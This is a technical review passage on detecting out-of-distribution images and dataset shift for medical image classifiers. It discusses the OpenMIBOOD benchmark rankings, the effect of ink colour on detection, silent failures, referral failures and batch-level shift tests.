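ImageNet-V2 is a closer analogy to a change of hospital, because researchers collected this second set of test photographs by imitating ImageNet's original procedure. According to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), most scores of this kind have an AUROC of only 54 to 59 on it. Small shifts are therefore hard to detect even in natural images, for which the scores were developed.

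### The OpenMIBOOD benchmark

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for natural images, divides unfamiliar images into two groups. Near-OOD images show new classes but resemble the familiar images in content or style. Far-OOD images differ in both and should be easier to detect. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to medicine, using 14 datasets to test 24 scores on three classifiers. It adds a third group, covariate-shifted images, which look different from the familiar images but can still be given the same labels.

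| | Tissue (MIDOG) | Surgery (PhaKIR) | Brain scans (OASIS-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Dividing cell, lookalike or neither | Which instrument, if any | Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition |
| Covariate-shifted | Two other scanners | Medium or heavy smoke | Another MRI setting; another scanner |
| Near OOD | Other tumour types, some from dogs | Other instruments and operations | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
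| Far OOD | Cervical and breast cells with other stains | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

Assigning images to groups takes some judgement. The CT scans show the same people as the in-distribution MRI scans, so the labels still apply. But Gutbrod and colleagues count the CT scans as near OOD because a classifier trained on MRI is likely to fail on them.

Researchers also disagree about how a good score should treat covariate-shifted images. One setting in the newer version of OpenOOD counts them as in-distribution, so a good score accepts them. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical training sets are often too small to train a classifier that handles such shifts, and that detecting the shifts can matter more than handling them. A score that accepts every image from a new scanner would do well in the OpenOOD setting but badly if the goal is to detect shifts.

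### A reversal in the rankings

The team started the three classifiers from weights pretrained on photographs or, for the brain scans, on everyday videos, then fine-tuned all the weights on the medical images. The table gives each score's average AUROC on near-OOD data and its rank among the 24 scores. The ImageNet averages come from the per-dataset results in the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*.

| Score | Medical images | ImageNet |
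|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 96.14 (1st) | 54.48 (23rd) |
| ViM | 80.74 (2nd) | 72.08 (19th) |
| Residual | 79.82 (3rd) | 48.37 (24th) |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 78.61 (4th) | 55.44 (22nd) |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.58 (5th) | 71.10 (20th) |
| SCALE | 59.67 (10th) | 81.36 (1st) |
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.19 (17th) | 76.02 (12th) |
| Energy | 48.81 (22nd) | 76.35 (11th) |
| DICE | 44.54 (24th) | 75.23 (15th) |

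The five best out-of-distribution scores on medical images are among the six worst on ImageNet. Across all 24 scores, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.47. An auditor who chose the best score on ImageNet would pick SCALE, which rescales the activations before computing the energy, and would get an AUROC of about 60 on the medical images.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. ViM's near-OOD AUROC was 98.40 on brain scans, 81.14 in surgery and 62.67 on tissue. Far-OOD images were not always easier to detect than near-OOD images. In surgery, ViM's AUROC fell to 55.34 on far-OOD images.

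### A new scanner and a new cell type

The scanner-shifted tissue images come closest to the auditor's problem. On these images, 23 of the 24 scores had average AUROCs between 48 and 60, while the Mahalanobis ensemble had 99.19. The table compares the ensemble with other scores and adds two tumour types whose images came from the same institute, scanner model and staining protocol as the familiar images. For those two, the main change is in the cells.

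| Score | AUROC, new scanners | Familiar images flagged when catching 95% from new scanners | AUROC, neuroendocrine tumour | AUROC, melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 99.19 | 2% | 71.50 | 73.78 |
| Residual | 60.26 | 89% | 64.48 | 54.89 |
| ViM | 59.73 | 88% | 61.97 | 50.65 |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.97 | 88% | 63.25 | 50.62 |
| Energy | 54.46 | 94% | 60.90 | 54.97 |

The rates in the third column must be shares of familiar images, because the rate for each tissue dataset is a multiple of 1/251 and there are 251 familiar test images. This means that to catch 95% of the images from the new scanners, ViM would also have to flag 88% of the familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues incorrectly describe the rates as errors at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

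The ensemble computes the Mahalanobis distance at several layers instead of only the last hidden one, and adds up the results with a weight for each layer:

g(x) = −Σ_l w_l × min over c of d_l(x, c)

A new scanner changes the colours and edges that early layers detect. Later layers partly discard this information because the classifier does not need it for diagnosis. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of the ensemble's success comes from detecting changes in appearance, which would explain why it did so much worse when only the cell type changed. The ensemble could easily fail to flag a new disease photographed on a familiar machine.

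Unlike most other scores, the ensemble also needs unfamiliar images to set its weights. The weights come from a logistic regression trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar validation images. In the benchmark, the unfamiliar validation images came from the same near-OOD datasets used for testing, but an auditor at the original hospital may have no such images.

The covariate-shifted and far-OOD images were not used to fit the weights, so the results on them give some idea of whether the weights transfer. On tissue and brain scans, the ensemble's AUROC for these groups was at least 99. The tissue test was favourable, though, because five of the seven near-OOD tissue groups also differed in scanner or stain, so the fit could favour layers that react to such changes. In surgery, the ensemble's AUROC was 84.43 for heavy smoke but 45.67 for medium smoke, which is worse than guessing.

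Krumpl and colleagues refitted the ensemble's weights with different validation sets and got very different results. The ensemble relied on early layers for some tissue shifts, intermediate layers for some surgical shifts, and later layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet produced different weights.

A score fitted to unfamiliar images may also learn to recognise the particular dataset they came from. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this on natural images by fitting each score twice, once with images from the test dataset and once with images from other datasets only. Without images from the test dataset, a linear score using all the activations fell from 98.91 to 91.65 on ImageNet and from 94.51 to 74.70 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is worse than the 80.84 from a score that used no unfamiliar images.

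Scores that combined only two or four quantities lost 0.75 to 2.52 points, and choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no loss. The ensemble has only one weight per layer, so its loss may also be small. Lee and Kang did not test medical images, where datasets may differ in other ways.

Scanner changes were easier to detect in brain scans. ViM had an AUROC of 97.63 and nearest neighbours 97.56, but energy, at 47.92, was no better than guessing. The team tested only one withheld scanner, the only one of eight with a different image orientation. They realigned its scans to match the others, but traces of the original orientation or the realignment may have made the scans easier to recognise.

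### More confident on unfamiliar instruments

On surgical images, several output-based scores were worse than guessing. Gutbrod and colleagues traced one case to the classifier's label for a grasper, a tool for holding tissue. When the classifier assigned this label, its mean confidence was 79.07% on familiar images and 94.04% on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. The activations for the robotic instruments were mostly close to those for graspers, and the classifier seems to have used this label for instruments that fitted no other class.

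The familiar test images all came from a single operation, and only 40 of the 427 frames show a grasper. The 79.07% figure may therefore rest on few images, and another operation might give a different result. But the problem extends beyond this label. On all the robotic images, the AUROC was 34.61 for maximum softmax probability and 14.38 for energy.

An AUROC of 14.38 means the score separates the two groups quite well but in the wrong direction. Reversing it would raise the AUROC to 85.62, but the same reversal would lower energy's AUROC on Cholec80, another set of unfamiliar surgical images, from 60.77 to 39.23. Without examples of the unfamiliar images, an auditor cannot know which direction is right.

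Some activation-based scores detected the robotic instruments well. The AUROC was 94.81 for the one-layer Mahalanobis distance and 95.46 for Residual, but only 40.92 for nearest neighbours. A likely reason, illustrated by the points (3, 0) and (0, 1.5), is that the robotic images lie close to familiar ones in ordinary distance but deviate in directions where familiar images hardly vary.

Smoke was hard to detect for a different reason. It often appeared away from the instrument, while the classifier relied mainly on the region around the instrument, so medium smoke probably changed the activations little. On images with medium smoke, the AUROC was 63.64 for ViM and 23.74 for energy.

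A classifier can be right to be confident on unfamiliar images. The classifier was more confident in the label "no instrument" on the bowel-polyp images than on familiar ones, and that label is correct for 990 of the 1,000 polyp images. The benchmark still counts this confidence as a failure to detect unfamiliar images.

### Is the reversal about medicine?

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs. The average standard deviation of pixel intensity was 0.148 for the tissue images and 0.149 for the surgical ones, compared with 0.226 for ImageNet. Medical classifiers also tend to have few classes. Both factors could make the activations of familiar images more compact, which would help scores based on distance. They think the greater variation in photographs favours scores based on the class outputs.

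They offer this as a starting point for research and did not test it. Three datasets are too few to establish a link, and the benchmark changes the images, the number of classes and the training at once. Researchers could test this directly by training classifiers on ImageNet with different numbers of classes, or with reduced contrast, and checking whether the ranking changes.

Other results suggest that the ranking depends heavily on the classifier's training. The next table compares energy with the one-layer Mahalanobis distance for three ImageNet classifiers. The first and third rows come from the SAID experiments and the second from Krumpl and colleagues. Each row averages over the same seven unfamiliar datasets, with equal weight for near images, far images and very different images such as handwritten digits.

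| ImageNet classifier | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85 | 73 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 42 | 90 |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 69 | 88 |

Every row uses the same familiar and unfamiliar images, and the first two classifiers have the same design, so pixel variation and the number of classes cannot explain why the better score changes. If Gutbrod and colleagues had used the newer ResNet-50 weights for their ImageNet comparison, they might have found a much weaker reversal or none.

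The number of classes may still partly explain which score works better. Krumpl and colleagues compared two similar networks trained on small photographs. Mahalanobis and energy did about equally well with 10 classes (88.66 and 87.49), but energy was clearly better with 100 (81.01 against 63.83). This fits the proposed explanation, but Mahalanobis does much better than energy on the newer ResNet-50, which has 1,000 classes.

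*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) isolates the effect of training by testing 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Krumpl and colleagues cite it as evidence that distance-based scores are more stable across training methods than other scores. A distance-based score is therefore a reasonable first choice for a medical classifier, but the auditor still needs to test it on that classifier's weights.

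### Newer medical benchmarks

Krumpl and colleagues retested OpenMIBOOD alongside natural and industrial images. They also proposed PRISM, a score that uses several layers and is fitted without unfamiliar images. It scales each layer's activations to length 1, joins them into one vector, and finds the 512 directions in which familiar images vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them.

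| Score | OpenMIBOOD | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 98.41 | 54.41 |
| PRISM | 94.86 | 89.96 |
| ViM | 81.02 | 85.54 |
| Energy | 55.10 | 41.68 |
| DICE | 40.75 | 39.29 |

PRISM did well on both natural and medical images with the same settings, so it looks like a better default than the ensemble when an auditor has no unfamiliar images for fitting. But when its two parts were used alone, the part outside the main directions worked better on OpenMIBOOD (95.72 against 91.42) and the Mahalanobis part worked better on ImageNet (89.94 against 76.39).

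These averages cover near-OOD, far-OOD and very different images, including photographs given to the medical classifiers. They exclude OpenMIBOOD's covariate-shifted group. PRISM uses early layers, which gives some reason to expect it to detect a new scanner, but the comparison did not measure this.

Other recent benchmarks define near and far OOD differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses near OOD for a diagnosis withheld from training within one dataset, and far OOD for a different dataset, often of another type of image. Neither category represents the same diagnoses at another hospital, so an auditor would learn little about a change of scanner from high scores in both.

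*CURE-OOD* (2026) tests out-of-distribution detection for models that predict patients' survival from medical images, focusing on differences in how the images were made. Such differences are common in survival studies, which may collect images over many years from several hospitals, and even identical scanners may run with different settings. But survival models predict how long patients live instead of choosing among diagnoses, so scores that need a class, such as maximum softmax probability or the Mahalanobis distance to each diagnosis, can't be applied to them directly.

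## Which harmful changes do the scores miss?

A high AUROC on a benchmark shows that a score separates the unfamiliar images in that benchmark from the familiar ones. Premise 5 instead requires the score to flag the unfamiliar images that the classifier would get wrong. A score can miss these images if they produce ordinary activations. It can also detect changes very well and still miss most errors, because many errors are unrelated to unfamiliarity.

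### Features the classifier never needed

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training does not require a classifier to learn the features that would reveal an unfamiliar image. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares some of the patterns that mark a truck, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence. They trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's activations with those of the training images, separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7.

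To find out how much of this error a better score could remove, they built what they call an oracle. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar photographs. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, then tested it on held-out images. No real detector has this advantage, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive. They also computed the Mahalanobis distance twice, once with all the activations and once with only the directions that worked best for the unfamiliar set in question. Writing A for the AUROC, the shortfall of the ordinary distance splits into three parts:

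1 − A_all = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_selected − A_all) + (A_oracle − A_selected)

The shortfall in AUROC has three parts: error from indistinguishable features, which remains even when the oracle has access to the answers; error from irrelevant features; and all other error. For example, if the AUROC were 88 for the oracle, 82 with selected directions and 70 with all directions, the 30-point shortfall would consist of 12 points from indistinguishable features (100 − 88), 12 from irrelevant features (82 − 70) and 6 from all other error (88 − 82).

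Irrelevant features can make a distance-based score much worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Suppose unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in one activation, and the activations are independent. The distance from the mean in that activation alone has an AUROC of about 97. Adding 511 activations that carry no information lowers the AUROC to about 58, because their random variation obscures the one useful difference.

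In the experiments, selecting the best directions raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the two transformers, irrelevant features explained almost the whole gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle. But the 32 directions that helped most with one unfamiliar set made detection worse on the others. Increasing network size reduced the problem only slowly. Even with DINOv2, a very large network, indistinguishable features caused more than five points of error on the hardest set.

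Li and colleagues call that part irreducible, which is too strong, because the oracle uses a straight boundary through one layer's activations. A curved boundary or an earlier layer might do better. Gutbrod and colleagues' ensemble, which detected new tissue scanners very well, used several layers. Li and colleagues' argument is more convincing for unfamiliar diseases than for unfamiliar scanners, since early layers may retain traces of a scanner but need not encode what makes a new disease different.

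Scores based on the classifier's confidence are also poor at separating familiar but ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. For example, some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60. A borderline mole would presumably cause the same problem in a clinic.

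Modelling the images directly, without a classifier, does not avoid the difficulty. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar images have a single measurement with mean 0, unfamiliar ones have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar images gives the same score to values equally far above and below 0, and its AUROC is about 86. Ranking images by the measurement itself gives 92, but choosing that rule requires knowing that unfamiliar images have higher values.

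*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score that reduces an image to one number can detect every change in the image population if different images can have the same score. The relative frequencies of images that share a score can change while the distribution of scores stays exactly the same.

As with the device name in the earlier example, the scores may have the same distribution for early and late referrals even if the classifier is much less accurate on late ones. Accuracy would then be lower at a hospital that sees only late referrals, but every summary of the scores would be the same. The theorem rules out any general guarantee that a hospital with a familiar score distribution has a familiar mix of patients, but it does not establish how often hospitals differ in this way.

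### Red ink and black ink

The ink marks that surgeons sometimes draw around skin lesions can also be unfamiliar to a classifier. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, used such marks to test which changes a score detects. They trained networks on 25,266 images without ink, rulers or colour charts to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, then tested 40 detection methods on images with ink or charts. Across this and two other datasets, they labelled the colour of the added object in 11,355 images.

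Most methods detected an object better when its colour resembled a lesion's. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

The ink result is less certain than that figure suggests, because only 22 images had red ink alone, against 839 with black. The AUROC for red ink was 77.0, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way by a standard formula. The team repeated the test with 25 trained networks and got a very small p-value, but this only rules out luck in the training. The colour chart sample is larger, with 947 small charts in lesion-like colours and 1,186 in other colours. There the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 96.7 and 95.4, so the effect was much smaller.

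Images with red charts might differ from those with blue charts in other ways, so the researchers recoloured the charts and left the rest of each image unchanged. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC from 96.7 to 93.8. Giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4 to 96.1. Colour itself therefore has an effect, though a modest one for this score and these objects.

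An experiment on chest X-rays tested whether the cause is similarity to the region the classifier uses. The networks had to detect an enlarged heart, which appears bright. When the team added small squares to the images, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by about 6 points of AUROC. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect, by about 4 points.

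### Why a large change can get a small score

The proposed explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which familiar images vary a lot. Lesions come in many shades, so these directions may include those that encode colour. If so, black ink can change the activations more than red ink does and still score as more familiar.

Anthony and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each main direction of the training activations separated lesion-coloured objects from the others. Directions that separated the colours well tended to have higher variance (rank correlation 0.47). Scores that use activations were also affected most, losing an average of 7.1 points when the colour was unlike a lesion, compared with 1.5 points for scores that rely on the classifier's output.

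The team tried two remedies. One was to vary brightness, contrast and saturation at random during training. The table gives the AUROC for red ink, followed by that for the other inks:

| Score | No variation | Light variation | Heavy variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 / 63.6 | 85.6 / 70.9 | 87.3 / 75.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.8 / 68.7 | 63.5 / 71.8 | 58.4 / 71.7 |
| DICE | 69.0 / 71.3 | 61.8 / 71.6 | 58.1 / 71.6 |

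With the Mahalanobis distance, both colours became easier to detect, but the gap between them barely changed. With the other two scores, red ink became harder to detect. Heavy variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 points, whereas light variation lowered it by only 0.1. Light variation might therefore be worth using with the Mahalanobis distance, even though it does not solve the problem it was meant to solve.

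The other remedy removes the five directions most sensitive to the objects' colour before computing the score. The researchers chose these directions using the colour charts and tested the remedy on the ink images. The gap narrowed for several activation-based scores, but not all. This only partly supports the explanation. Deleting a direction cannot restore the weight of a deviation along it, so the improvement probably comes from directions that respond to ink of any colour. An auditor would also need images with coloured objects to find the five directions.

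The team reported the layer or setting that detected each type of object best, so even the choice of layer depended on such images. In some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. An auditor who chooses a layer before seeing any ink should expect lower figures than these.

### The classifier's task decides what stands out

If a network learns only what its task requires, changing the task should change which images look unfamiliar to it. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested this on fetal ultrasound images in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. They trained networks of the same design on the same images, each for one of four tasks: identifying the body part, the scanner model, the type of ultrasound image or the mother's weight group. For each task they compared eight uncertainty scores, training five networks per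 score, for a total of 160.

For almost every score, the networks trained to identify scanners were the best at detecting images from another site and lower-quality images from African clinics. The networks trained to identify body parts did best when the new images came from the original source but showed different anatomy. An auditor would normally compute the score from a body-part network because it performs the clinical task, but that would often be the wrong choice for detecting a new scanner.

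Wong and colleagues then used the same scores to decide which images to withhold from the body-part classifier. Scores from the scanner networks had detected the change of source better than scores from the body-part networks, but they generally gave lower accuracy on the remaining images. A scanner network can recognise an image from a different machine, but it has learned nothing about whether the image will be hard to classify.

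### Unfamiliar and wrong

Each image at the new hospital falls into one of four groups:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | No flag needed | An OOD score will usually miss the error |
| **Unfamiliar** | A flag causes a needless referral | A flag prevents a silent failure |

An OOD benchmark compares the two rows, whereas a doctor who has to decide which diagnoses to check needs to compare the two columns.

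The difference can be large. Among 1,000 hypothetical patients, 800 have familiar images and 200 have unfamiliar ones. The classifier misclassifies 15% of the familiar images and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. The detector has an AUROC of about 99 and flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. Within each group, its flags are unrelated to the classifier's errors.

| | Images | Errors | Images flagged | Errors flagged |
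|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 120 | 40 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 40 | 190 | 38 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 230 | 44 |

The detector is nearly perfect at its own task, but it misses 116 of the 160 errors. It catches 44, while referring 230 patients at random would catch about 37. Among the patients it does not flag, the error rate is 15.1%, barely lower than the original 16%.

A score that separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 80 would be far more useful. If its values for the two groups were normally distributed with equal spread, 230 referrals would catch about 93 errors and leave an error rate of about 9%. An auditor therefore needs to know how well a score separates errors from correct answers, which a high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images does not measure.

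### Silent failures

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested how well nine confidence scores catch errors on four medical imaging tasks. They altered the images with blur, noise and changes in brightness, and withheld some clinical sites and some forms of disease from training.

Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve. One sorts the images by confidence, computes the error rate among the k most confident images for every k, and averages the results. With four images and one error, the average is 6% if the error has the lowest confidence and 52% if it has the highest. The measure therefore penalises both errors and misplaced confidence. These are the results in per cent for the classifier's ordinary confidence, where lower is better:

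| | No change | Altered images | New site or batch | New form of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

For skin lesions, a new clinical site did little harm on average. Withholding one group of lesions (benign keratosis-like growths and malignant actinic keratoses) from training caused the worst failure in the experiment, raising the figure from 0.5% to 49.3%. An audit that checked only for new cameras would have missed this failure. The best of the nine scores reduced the figure only to 45.5%.

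None of the more elaborate scores was reliably better than ordinary confidence. Averaging the predictions of many slightly altered copies of the network helped a little overall. One method was the best when one skin clinic was the new site but did poorly when another clinic was, so doing well at one site did not predict doing well at another.

### When the most confident cases are wrong

Referring the most uncertain cases is meant to leave a classifier with those it handles better, but this can fail when the images come from a different country. In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy on American images and tested it on Indian ones. Its AUROC was 94 on all the Indian images, 91 on those left after they removed the most uncertain half, and 82 after they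 removed the most uncertain 70%. On new American images, referral generally improved the AUROC.

The cause was a group of healthy Indian patients whom the network confidently called diseased. Referral increases the effect of such errors on the AUROC. Suppose 15 of 300 healthy images score above every diseased image and the other 285 score below them all, which gives an AUROC of 95%. If referral removes 200 of the 285 correctly ranked healthy images and none of the 15, the AUROC falls to 85%.

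The fall in AUROC makes referral look worse than it was. Averaged over all referral rates, accuracy on the patients who were not referred was 90%, compared with 86% without referral. However, the network's most confident diagnoses of disease were correct less often than its confidence implied.

Two changes helped. Split referral sends the same share of positive and negative predictions to the doctor, starting with the least certain in each group. Adversarial training uses unlabelled images from the new setting to discourage activations that reveal where an image came from. The table averages performance over all referral rates, and its chest X-rays also come from a different source than the training images:

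| Method | Retinopathy, AUROC | Retinopathy, accuracy | Chest X-rays, AUROC | Chest X-rays, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 86.8 | 91.7 | 83.6 | 75.4 |
| Split referral | 96.4 | 94.4 | 88.0 | 84.4 |
| Adversarial training | 97.9 | 96.0 | 88.2 | 84.6 |
| Importance weighting | 85.1 | 91.5 | 82.2 | 76.1 |

Split referral is attractive because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues prove that it makes accuracy rise steadily with the referral rate, provided that images with higher scores are more often diseased. The scores must be correctly ordered but need not be well calibrated. An auditor still needs local labels to check the ordering. Adversarial training carries the risk described earlier, that a network can match the activations of two hospitals by discarding evidence of the disease.

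### Newer tests

The problem persists in more recent studies. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) reports that referring cases by uncertainty can substantially worsen the classification of intensive-care patients' conditions. Correct predictions often had high uncertainty and wrong ones low uncertainty, especially for rare conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also describes confident errors in satellite image classifiers, so the problem isn't limited to medicine.

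*SpatialUQ* (2026) reports a more favourable result on the NIH chest X-rays. Its score referred 1,091 images, 4.3% of the test set, and the classifier had failed on 58.7% of them. The classifier failed on about a quarter of all the images, so the score found failures at more than twice the rate of random referral. But it caught only 640 of the 6,399 failures. A hospital would have to refer about 15% of its images to catch 30% of the failures. The paper advises against relying on the score under a severe change in the images.

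*CURE-OOD* directly compared how well shifts were detected with how much they reduced performance. It trained models to predict four cancer outcomes from CT scans and varied four scanner settings for each outcome, giving 16 combinations. It measured performance by the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order. The correlation between the drop in C-index and the AUROC of the paper's own detector was 0.26, and the rank correlation was 0.05.

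For example, a change in slice thickness reduced the C-index for regional recurrence by 0.16, but the detector's AUROC was 52. A change in exposure time reduced the C-index for overall survival by just 0.04, yet the AUROC was higher, at 62. Each test set had only 100 patients, so the individual figures are rough.

The detector ranks patients by total predicted risk, because it adds up the signed differences between a patient's predicted risk and the average in each time interval. It therefore flags patients with a poor prognosis, whether or not their scans are unusual, and scores patients with abnormally low predicted risk as highly familiar.

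### Is it prudent to flag harmless changes?

Anthony and colleagues defend flagging images even when the correct diagnosis has not changed. Ink can cover the signs a classifier needs, and a lucky correct answer is no reason to trust it. In their tests, purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9. These are serious losses, and the argument is persuasive for individual images where something hides or distorts the lesion.

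Li and colleagues reply, in effect, that developers should often want the opposite. Developers want a classifier to work on images from other hospitals, so they design and train networks to ignore harmless differences. Using the same network to signal those differences works against that aim. In one experiment that measured this conflict, training a network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar photographs improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar photographs by more than ten points.

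Whether a flag is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier errs on the flagged images and how often the doctor would. In the example with 1,000 patients, the classifier was wrong on 44 of the 230 flagged images. If doctors err on 5% of those 230 images, the referrals prevent about 32 errors, or one for every seven images read. If the classifier had erred on only 6% of the flagged images, doctors would have to read 100 images to prevent one error. Reading seven images may be worthwhile to catch a melanoma, but reading 100 could delay care for other patients. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) treats such trade-offs as clinical preferences that an algorithm has to take as given.

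Referring flagged images is hardest to justify when a change affects every patient. If a hospital takes all its images on a new scanner, a detector that recognises the scanner will refer every patient, even if the classifier is as accurate as before. The hospital also learns little from the flag, since it already knows which scanner it uses. Image records usually don't mention ink, so a score can be useful for finding individual images that are marked or obscured. For a new scanner, the hospital needs to know how often the classifier errs on its images, which it can measure by having doctors label a sample.

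## Can a shift be detected across a batch of images?

An out-of-distribution score rates one image at a time. If the source data covered all ages and the new hospital sees mainly elderly patients, every patient there resembles someone in the source data. Only the proportions differ, so even a perfect score would flag nobody. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this limitation and showed that a test on a group of images can still detect the change.

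Suppose that half of the source patients are women and that software can read a patient's sex from the image without error. A batch of n images from the new hospital contains 30% women. If nothing had changed, the share of women would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), so

z = (0.30 − 0.50) / √(0.25/n)

With 100 images, z is −4, which would almost never happen by chance. With 20 images, z is about −1.8, which is inside the usual limits of ±1.96. Errors by the software make the change harder to detect. If the software is right 80% of the time, it will label about 38% of the batch as women. With 100 images, z is then only −2.4, and the auditor needs about 280 images to get back to −4.

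A change in patient mix matters if the classifier is better on some groups than on others. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) describes a diabetic retinopathy classifier trained on images from several Californian hospitals. Its sensitivity was 79% for Indian patients, 54% for White patients and 50% for Native American patients. The last figure is rough, because the reported accuracy implies that only about 45 of the Native American test images showed disease that needed referral.

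### Three ways to compare two batches

In practice, nobody tells the auditor which characteristic has changed. A batch test therefore compares the two sets of images as a whole and asks whether they could plausibly come from the same distribution. One option is to train a classifier to tell the two hospitals apart:

1. Split each hospital's images into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a network to predict which hospital each training image came from. This requires no diagnoses.
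3. Run the network on the test parts, and subtract its average score for one hospital's images from its average score for the other's.
4. Pool the test images, shuffle the hospital labels many times, and recompute the difference each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

A simpler version uses only accuracy. If the test set has 100 images from each hospital and the network identifies the right hospital for 120 of the 200, z is 0.10/√(0.25/200), or about 2.8.

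Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares how similar images are within and between hospitals. An encoder first turns each image into a list of numbers. The similarity of two lists a and b is usually

κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For source images s and s′ and target images t and t′,

MMD² = mean κ(s, s′) + mean κ(t, t′) − 2 × mean κ(s, t)

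In the example with women and men, let the similarity be 1 for two patients of the same sex and 0 otherwise. Two random source patients match 50% of the time, two target patients 58% of the time, and one from each hospital 50% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if both hospitals had the same share of women. As before, shuffling the hospital labels gives the p-value. In a deep kernel test, the auditor also trains a network to maximize the discrepancy, which requires extra images from both hospitals.

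The test that takes the least work uses the diagnostic classifier's own outputs. For each diagnosis, the auditor collects the predicted probabilities at both hospitals and finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of source images but only 45% of target images get a melanoma probability below 0.1, the gap is at least 0.15. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test converts this gap into a p-value. Because there is one test per diagnosis, the auditor divides the significance level by the number of diagnoses. With five diagnoses and a significance level of 0.05, the auditor reports a shift if at least one p-value is below 0.01.

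*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared tests of all three kinds on handwritten digits and small photographs. The output test did best overall. With 100 target images, it detected 47% of the simulated shifts, compared with 21% for the classifier-based test. With 10,000 images, the rates were 79% and 67%.

### Results on retinal images

Koch and colleagues established these tests in medical imaging with a comparison that used 130,486 retinal images, and they found that a different test performed best. In each experiment, the target batch contained only one subgroup of the source patients or images. The table shows how often two of the tests detected the shift in test batches of 50, 100 and 500 images, after training on 1,000 images from each distribution.

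| Target batch contains only | Classifier-based test | Deep kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 97% / 100% / 100% | 26% / 40% / 100% |
| One ethnic group | 72% / 84% / 93% | 34% / 35% / 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 47% / 81% / 100% | 12% / 15% / 42% |
| Women | 4% / 8% / 4% | 9% / 12% / 18% |

The classifier-based test usually did much better than the deep kernel test, although the deep kernel test overtook it on the ethnicity shift at 500 images. Memory limits meant using smaller images for the deep kernel test, but this doesn't explain most of the gap, because the classifier-based test usually did better on the smaller images too. With 100 images, the output test reliably detected the shift involving patients with other eye diseases. It did worse on most other shifts, probably because many of them hardly changed the predicted diagnoses.

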